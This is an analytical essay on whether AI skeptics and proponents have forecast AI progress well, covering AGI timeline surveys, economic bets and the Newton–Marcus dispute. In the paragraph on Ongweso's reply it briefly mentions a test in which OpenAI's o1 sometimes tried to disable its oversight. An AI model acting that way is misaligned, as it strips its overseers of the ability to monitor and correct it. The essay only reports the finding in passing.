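People often say that skeptics underestimate how quickly benchmark scores will improve and that proponents overestimate how quickly economic effects will appear. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has put it more carefully, saying that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect.

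The record supports the claim about benchmarks fairly well. The cautious forecasters missed in the same direction on all four questions in the tournament. Proponents missed in both directions, which suggests they had roughly the right pace in mind but were unsure of the details.

The claim about economic effects is only half right, because proponents expected AI to replace people too soon but underestimated how much people would pay for its help. A group made up largely of proponents underestimated revenue by almost half, though it greatly overestimated public concern. AI still fails at most complete freelance projects, and Musk has repeatedly pushed back his forecasts of machines that can replace anyone. Revenue can grow despite these failures because customers will pay for a system that does part of a job well, whereas the Remote Labor Index counts only complete projects.

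These results rest on few cases. Only three claims in the table test usefulness, and two of those are about the revenue of the same few companies. Gary Marcus is the only prominent skeptic with a result on usefulness, and it depends on a substitute model. Timing also skews the AGI rows. A proponent's forecast that AGI will arrive by 2025 can fail in 2025, but a skeptic's forecast that it won't arrive by 2030 can't be confirmed until then. Proponents' mistakes about AGI therefore show up first, even if skeptics turn out to have made bigger ones.

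Economic bets made this year should eventually help test both sides' predictions. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 that US output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other stake $240,000 that it won't. At these stakes, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so even these proponents needn't think it likely.

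Another skeptic, deBoer, has offered a bet that would settle less. *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026) proposes a three-year bet that the economy will stay within a long list of limits. *zeshen's Shortform* quotes some of them, including a 35% ceiling on the richest 1%'s share of income. The limits are so wide that deBoer might still win even if AGI arrived in 2028.

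### Current forecasts of AGI

Most forecasts now put AGI much sooner than they did five years ago. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. They report that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 50 years away to about five. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

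| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | First general AI system |
| *AI 2027* forecasters, November 2025 | 2030 to 2035 | AI that does virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | 2034 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
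| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Machines that outperform people at every task |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | 2047 | AI better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 2050 | The same |

The last two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the institute's panel thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts in effect gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

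Part of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The same AI researchers who chose 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task chose 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption to take. Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the researchers' forecasts shifted after a year of news. Definitions don't explain all of the spread, because people who work together and look at the same data still disagree widely.

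Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the people behind these methods follow the same news and read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The shift also doesn't show that the new dates are right. As the RAND researchers say, the field lacks settled forecasts that could be used to check anyone's accuracy.

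A few predictions will be settled soon. Musk's latest deadline is the end of 2027, when the bet between Marcus and Brundage also ends. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put it at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

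## Are the skeptics fairly described?

Nobody can score a skeptic's prediction without first getting it right, and many skeptics complain that their opponents argue against views they don't hold. Three tests help to check such a complaint:

- Does the person described hold the view?
- Is the view typical of the group?
- Is it the strongest form of the group's case?

A description that fails the first test is a straw man, because nobody holds the view. One that passes it but fails either of the others is a weak man, a view somebody does hold but whose refutation leaves better or more common objections unanswered. Refuting a weak man can still be useful if many people hold the view, provided the writer doesn't claim to have answered everyone else.

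### Casey Newton and "fake and sucks"

In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024, Casey Newton divided AI critics into two camps. External critics, who write newsletters and post on social networks, think AI "is fake and sucks". Internal critics, who build or study AI, think it is "real and dangerous". To show that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice.

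Newton then summarised the first camp's view and wrote that he had come to associate it with Gary Marcus. Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* and again a few days later in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. The table compares Newton's summary with those replies.

| Newton's summary of the camp | What Marcus wrote | Match |
|---|---|---|
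| LLMs can't become superintelligent | More data and computation won't turn LLMs into AGI; the field needs new ideas | Close |
| Making models bigger brings diminishing returns | He would "bet a lot" on this, now or very soon | Yes |
| AI companies may never get past these limits | Progress may slow for five years, but not forever | No |
| Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment | The investment is unlikely to pay off | Yes |
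| Superintelligence is unlikely soon, if ever | AGI will come, but not soon | Half |
| LLMs will go the way of NFTs (digital collectibles whose market collapsed) | LLMs will survive as one tool among many | No |

Marcus goes too far in calling the view "not remotely" his, since he accepts most of the reasons in Newton's list and rejects only the most dismissive conclusions. Newton had some grounds for attributing those conclusions to him, because Marcus had predicted that AI "will soon flame out". But Marcus had also told Newton by email, before the essay appeared, that AGI would come, and Newton himself reports in the essay that Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive by some route other than generative AI. The summary is therefore a straw man on whether AGI will ever arrive, and Newton had the evidence to correct it.

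Newton partly withdrew the charge within the essay, writing that Marcus doesn't say exactly that AI is fake and sucks, but that his arguments are useful to people who do. This changes the complaint from what Marcus believes to who uses his arguments. Marcus compared it to noting that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music.

Newton's essay describes the group no better. Marcus listed 15 other critics of LLMs whom it doesn't mention. Riley, in Cognitive Resonance, responded to Newton's two groups of skeptics with nine. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane also accused Newton of attacking a straw man.

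David Karpf, a George Washington University professor who generally admires Casey Newton's reporting, best explained what Newton left out. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf distinguishes two ways a technology can do harm. It may work as intended but on a scale that nobody prepared for, which is the danger Newton had in mind. Or institutions may come to depend on it although it doesn't work. Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and directs police to it. Police departments spent millions on it, but its error rate stayed too high, and officers wasted time and harassed innocent people. Skeptics like Karpf think AI is dangerous partly because it doesn't do what its sellers promise, so they fit neither of Newton's two camps, which treat "fake" and "dangerous" as opposites.

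The replies weren't always fair to Newton either. In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) rightly objected that Newton had misrepresented the only critic he named and ignored the industry's finances. But he also suggested that Newton would overlook deepfakes and assassination drones as long as hundreds of millions of people used chatbots. Newton had warned about attacks on Amazon's systems, which had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day, and about a test in which OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to disable its oversight. Marcus accused Newton of assuming that a stupid AI can't be dangerous, though Newton had written that both camps agree AI could go very badly.

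Newton defended his framing in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* and on Bluesky. According to Marcus, Newton claimed that few skeptics are interested in whether scaling will lead to superintelligence. The claim is wrong about Marcus, who has written about that question since his newsletter's first post, but it may be true of many others, because a novelist or teacher can object to AI without any view on scaling.

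Newton ended his original essay by asking everyone to plan for a world in which scaling keeps working. Marcus agreed, writing that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns would be reason to prepare immediately, because a global treaty tends to take a decade. So Marcus, whom Newton accused of offering false comfort, already accepted Newton's main practical request. Newton's essay attributes to Marcus a weaker position than the one he holds, and it treats weak skeptical arguments as representative of skeptics in general.

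### Did Marcus say that deep learning would stop?

The phrase that opponents most often use against Marcus comes from his own essay, Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, the method behind LLMs. The essay makes three claims about it:

- The "scaling laws" that OpenAI reported in 2020, by which networks get better at predicting words as they grow, may not hold forever and don't measure comprehension.
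- Scaling may already be close to the point of diminishing returns.
- Deep learning will not produce trustworthy AI unless developers combine it with symbols and rules.

Marcus spends only a few paragraphs on scaling, and the rest is mostly about the third claim. He describes a network that mistook an apple for an iPod because a piece of paper reading "iPod" was stuck to it. He also cites a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, so a program can't win by memorising the map. But Marcus also says that symbols alone have done badly at recognising images and speech, and he praises AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, for combining both methods. He ends by saying that he feels some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years.

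Prominent opponents treated this as a forecast that AI would stop improving, which it was not. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) collects their reactions. Yann LeCun joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", and Elon Musk was still circulating a meme about the wall in June 2024. They were responding to the title, whose unqualified claim that deep learning *is* hitting a wall invites the misreading.

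LeCun gave a better answer in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a Noema essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They identify the supposed wall as symbolic reasoning, Marcus's main subject, and treat it as the latest in a series. An earlier one was deep learning's need for huge amounts of hand-labelled data, until models such as GPT-3 learned without labels. This answer passes all three tests, and it exposed a real disagreement. In his Noema reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus suspected that LeCun and Browning don't count a model as a hybrid if it *learned* to manipulate symbols. He thinks whether a system has the ability is a separate question from how it acquired it.

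Marcus's later accounts of his essay are accurate but selective. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about "why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". In 2025 he quoted two paragraphs as central, which make the first claim and include a comparison of scaling laws with Moore's Law. That claim has held up well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later made the same comparison, and developers began relying on much more than size.

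The next paragraph, which Marcus didn't quote, has aged worse. It begins, "Indeed, we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". Yet in his second reply to Newton, Marcus described 2019 to 2022 as a period of "reliable, rapid progress", which ended when OpenAI finished training GPT-4. His essay appeared in March 2022, during that period, so by his own later dating the suggestion was premature. He had hedged it with "may" and "perhaps", so it was more a poor guess than a failed prediction. But in the interview with Communications of the ACM, he also took credit for the phrase "diminishing returns", which comes from this paragraph.

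In his later summaries, Marcus also plays down the essay's third claim, which is still unsettled. Someone who read only those summaries would think he had been right about everything important in the essay, while someone who heard only his opponents' jokes would think he had said something plainly false. Citing the title as a forecast that progress would end is a straw man, but critics can fairly say that he hinted at a slowdown too early.

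### Schrittwieser's unnamed doubters

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who previously worked on AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, published "Failing to understand the exponential, again" in September 2025. He compares the debate about AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when many politicians and commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already pointed to one. The comparison relies on the familiar point that people intuitively underestimate exponential growth. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days, there are only 800 cases after nine days, but about 100,000 after 30.

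He describes two mistakes. Some people see that AI still makes errors and conclude that it will never do the job as well as a person. Others notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stalled. He names nobody who makes either mistake, so the first test cannot be applied directly.

At least one skeptic had come close to the second mistake. In December 2024, Marcus cited the small difference between Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2, whose scores on one benchmark were 34.3 and 35.1, as a sign of diminishing returns. But he also cited executives who had seen unpublished results and evidence that training data was running short, and he wrote that diminishing returns don't mean zero improvement. Schrittwieser's description therefore resembles one of Marcus's arguments but omits the evidence that strengthened it.

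The Covid comparison works best against people who deny premise 2, that the doubling will continue. It is much weaker against those who accept the trend but deny a later premise. The argument has to use METR's chart as a proxy for ability at other kinds of work, whereas a count of infections measures infections directly. Someone who disputes premise 3 is more like a doctor who accepts the case count but doubts that most of the cases are serious.

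Schrittwieser does offer evidence for premise 3. Besides METR's chart, he cites GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experienced professionals compare work by AI and by other professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The best models came close to the professionals' standard. This is better evidence than another software benchmark would be, though the tasks were well specified and self-contained. That same autumn, agents failed almost all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

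He has less to say about the other premises. On premise 4, he relies on the trend itself and thinks such steady improvement is unlikely to stop suddenly. His forecasts run only to the end of 2027 and don't depend on premise 5, so he can reasonably ignore it. His omission of premise 6 is more serious. He expected 2026 to be a pivotal year for the spread of AI through the economy, but didn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued five months earlier that adoption lags far behind ability.

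He predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark on METR's tasks in February, at a 50% success rate, so the essay is right that anyone who had expected the curve to flatten was wrong. But in October, models still seemed to fall well short of it on OpenAI's internal research tasks. The essay misses this kind of gap, which critics of premise 3 would have expected.

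The essay argues against a weak version of the skeptics' case. People do make the mistakes it describes, but correcting them doesn't answer Naam, Chollet or Narayanan. Other proponents have done better. The AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor by name and argued against six of their theses, including the claim that people can control advanced AI without first aligning its goals with theirs. Whether or not those arguments succeed, they address a view that prominent skeptics have defended at length.

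### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after it has been met. To prove this, a critic needs to show that someone stated a standard, AI met it, and the same person then demanded something else. With this many people in the dispute, a critic can easily end up comparing one person's standard with another's.

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the journal Nature that AGI had already arrived. They pointed out that LLMs can pass the Turing test, and argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no human has either. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature that this claim depends on a weakened meaning of AGI.

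Chen and colleagues' standard is lenient, but it isn't new. Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, and Kurzweil was using it as a milestone long before LLMs existed. Marcus also rejected the test before machines had passed it. His Nautilus essay, which appeared before ChatGPT, said that chatbots could game it by acting paranoid or uncooperative. Neither side has moved its goalposts on the Turing test, and they have disagreed from the start about what the standard should be.

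They disagree about what makes intelligence general. If it means being able to do many different things today, Chen and colleagues have a strong case. LLMs have a wider range than any single person, and an architect who can't transcribe music would also fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If it means being able to learn an unfamiliar job, as Chollet's definition implies, people are more general than LLMs, because the architect could learn to transcribe music. Most forecasts of AGI concern a system that could replace workers, and adopting a lenient definition doesn't make that system arrive sooner.

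Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the charge against skeptics in 2022, in a passage that Newton quotes. In his account, somebody releases an impressive AI, and somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, the objectors find slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats.

Marcus's defence, which he emailed to Newton, is that newer models often get the exact examples he published but miss slight variations on them. Fixing an error is indeed different from removing the weakness that caused it, but a critic who doesn't say in advance which variations count can use this distinction to dismiss any success. In December 2024 Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among several weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving robustly. Seven months later, AI systems reached the gold-medal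 standard on new Olympiad problems, which they couldn't have memorised, so at least in mathematics the improvement extends beyond the published examples.

Marcus hasn't always found an excuse. He admits that he was wrong about how quickly AI would solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Alexander's cycle also treats the objectors as one person. Karpf concedes that skeptics as a group kept saying that AI could handle text but not images, and then images but not video. If different people made these claims, the pattern shows that skeptics often underestimated progress, but not that any of them changed their standards.

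Some proponents can also be accused of moving the goalposts, in their case on scaling. Marcus quotes Nando de Freitas, then a DeepMind researcher, who said in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Much of developers' later progress came from training models to reason. The accusation is fair for anyone who said that size alone would be enough and now cites reasoning models as proof that they were right, but not for proponents who always expected other improvements.

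Karpf thinks the public forgives proponents' errors too easily. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and Karpf expects people to give him full credit even if it takes 20. (Karpf slightly misstates the prediction, as saying that *generative* AI would completely replace radiologists.) Karpf's rule is to be less forgiving of predictions that have more money and power behind them. That is a good way to decide which predictions to examine most closely, but who made a prediction doesn't change how wrong a missed date is.

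The charge of moving the goalposts is fair against particular people on particular claims, but neither side has shown that it is true of the other as a whole.

### Skeptics who did hold the crude views

Proponents can reply that they didn't invent the crude views. Karpf admits that a search of his posts would turn up some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably written while he was laughing at a headline, but he objects to having his jokes treated as his argument. In *The average AI criticism has gotten lazy, and that's dangerous*, another critic of the industry admits that he or she has written some lazy criticism too.

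Some of the mistaken claims were serious. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that the psychologist Steven Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at tasks such as adding one trophy to two others. Alexander says that in 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. By then GPT-4 could add the trophies, but Pinker doubted that models would improve exponentially.

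Such claims persist. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. In response, TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* said that an LLM "cannot reason" and has neither a memory nor a mental model of the world. By then AI systems had been solving new Olympiad problems for more than a year. Even this article doesn't quite say that AI is fake and sucks, since it calls LLMs "surprisingly useful".

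Ed Zitron takes a harsher view, and his newsletter reportedly has 80,000 subscribers, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* argues that he doesn't qualify as a skeptic, because a skeptic asks questions in good faith and bases a view on the answers. But if skeptics could disown anyone who argues badly, nobody could ever accuse them of a bad argument. Zitron is a skeptic in the ordinary sense, and a proponent who quotes him accurately is not attacking a straw man.

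It is harder to say how common the crude views are. In *The AI backlash backlash*, Read quotes the forecaster Nate Silver, who complained in 2025 of "smug dismissiveness" among left-wing intellectuals. Silver's other evidence was that two left-wing politicians had hardly mentioned AI on Twitter, which suggests a lack of interest more than a belief that AI doesn't work. Neither observation measures how many skeptics hold the crude views.

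The defence therefore refutes the claim that nobody ever said such things. It doesn't justify how Newton described Marcus, who had told him otherwise, or show that Schrittwieser's doubters are representative. A writer can rebut crude views fairly by quoting the people who hold them and not attributing those views to anyone else.

### Is the dispute only about speed and scale?

In November 2026 Williams tried to draw this line himself. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" consisting of three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than people at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. "Responsible" skeptics doubt this but accept that AI is progressing rapidly. They don't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities that AI has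 or will clearly soon have, or confidently predict that deep learning is about to stall.

Williams leans towards responsible skepticism, partly because extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he thinks that none of the skeptics' arguments is decisive, and that the best of them show only that the changes will be slower, more uneven or smaller than proponents expect, not that proponents are wrong about the direction. In Mounk's *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, he says he still expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time.

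Williams's description of skeptics is fairer than Newton's because it names responsible skeptics, including Narayanan, and credits them with serious arguments. But the label "responsible" fits arguments better than people. Williams links the phrase "hit a wall" to Marcus's 2022 essay as an example of irresponsible confidence, although Marcus hedged his claim about timing and expects AGI to arrive eventually. Williams also counts Pinker as responsible. If Alexander has reported Pinker's earlier statements correctly, Pinker used to deny abilities that AI was about to acquire, so either Williams is too generous to him or Pinker has changed his mind.

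Other critics dispute that AI is heading towards AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls the evidence for this "flimsy" and says that belief in it rests on faith in scaling laws. He thinks people who worry about AGI mistake progress in LLMs for progress in every kind of AI, though he doesn't consider them frauds. He wants policy to concentrate on harms with ample evidence, such as biased automated decisions. If he is right about the evidence, we don't know whether AI is on course for AGI, which is a weaker conclusion than that it isn't.

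In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown gives a technical reason for doubting that AI will become superhuman. Following a blogger who has worked in AI, he argues that reinforcement learning succeeds only in simple, closed worlds such as video games, because the trial and error it needs grows with the complexity of the world until it becomes impractical. This argument fits programs that learn from scratch, but LLMs learn a great deal from text before their reinforcement learning begins. Since Brown wrote, reinforcement learning has also worked well on tasks whose results a program can check, though his argument may still apply to other tasks.

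Others reject the question. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". Citing Emily Bender, it complains that the media treat people in the industry as authorities and put critics in a "sceptics box". That is a reasonable complaint about who gets believed, but it doesn't show whether AI is approaching human ability. Newport's title, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is blunter and does deny that AI is heading towards superintelligence.

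Pinker's present argument is a more serious challenge. As Alexander quotes him, Pinker says that intelligence isn't a single quantity that rises from animals to people to superintelligence, and that every system is good at some problems and bad at others. If so, "more intelligent than people" may not describe a level that AI could reach. Alexander replies that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "bigger" is sometimes ambiguous, and he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. That finding makes it hard to argue that each ability improves separately, but it doesn't show that abilities without a good benchmark, such as judgment about which problems matter, are improving too.

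Williams is right about most of the best-known skeptics. Narayanan, Marcus and LeCun all expect AI to become much more capable. LeCun disputes the direction of LLMs but not of AI as a whole. But part of Williams's conclusion follows from his definitions, because someone who denies that AI is clearly about to acquire an ability risks being classed as irresponsible. The objection from premise 3 concerns direction as well as speed. If models keep improving at tasks that a program can score while their judgment stays poor, they will be getting better without approaching superintelligence, even slowly.
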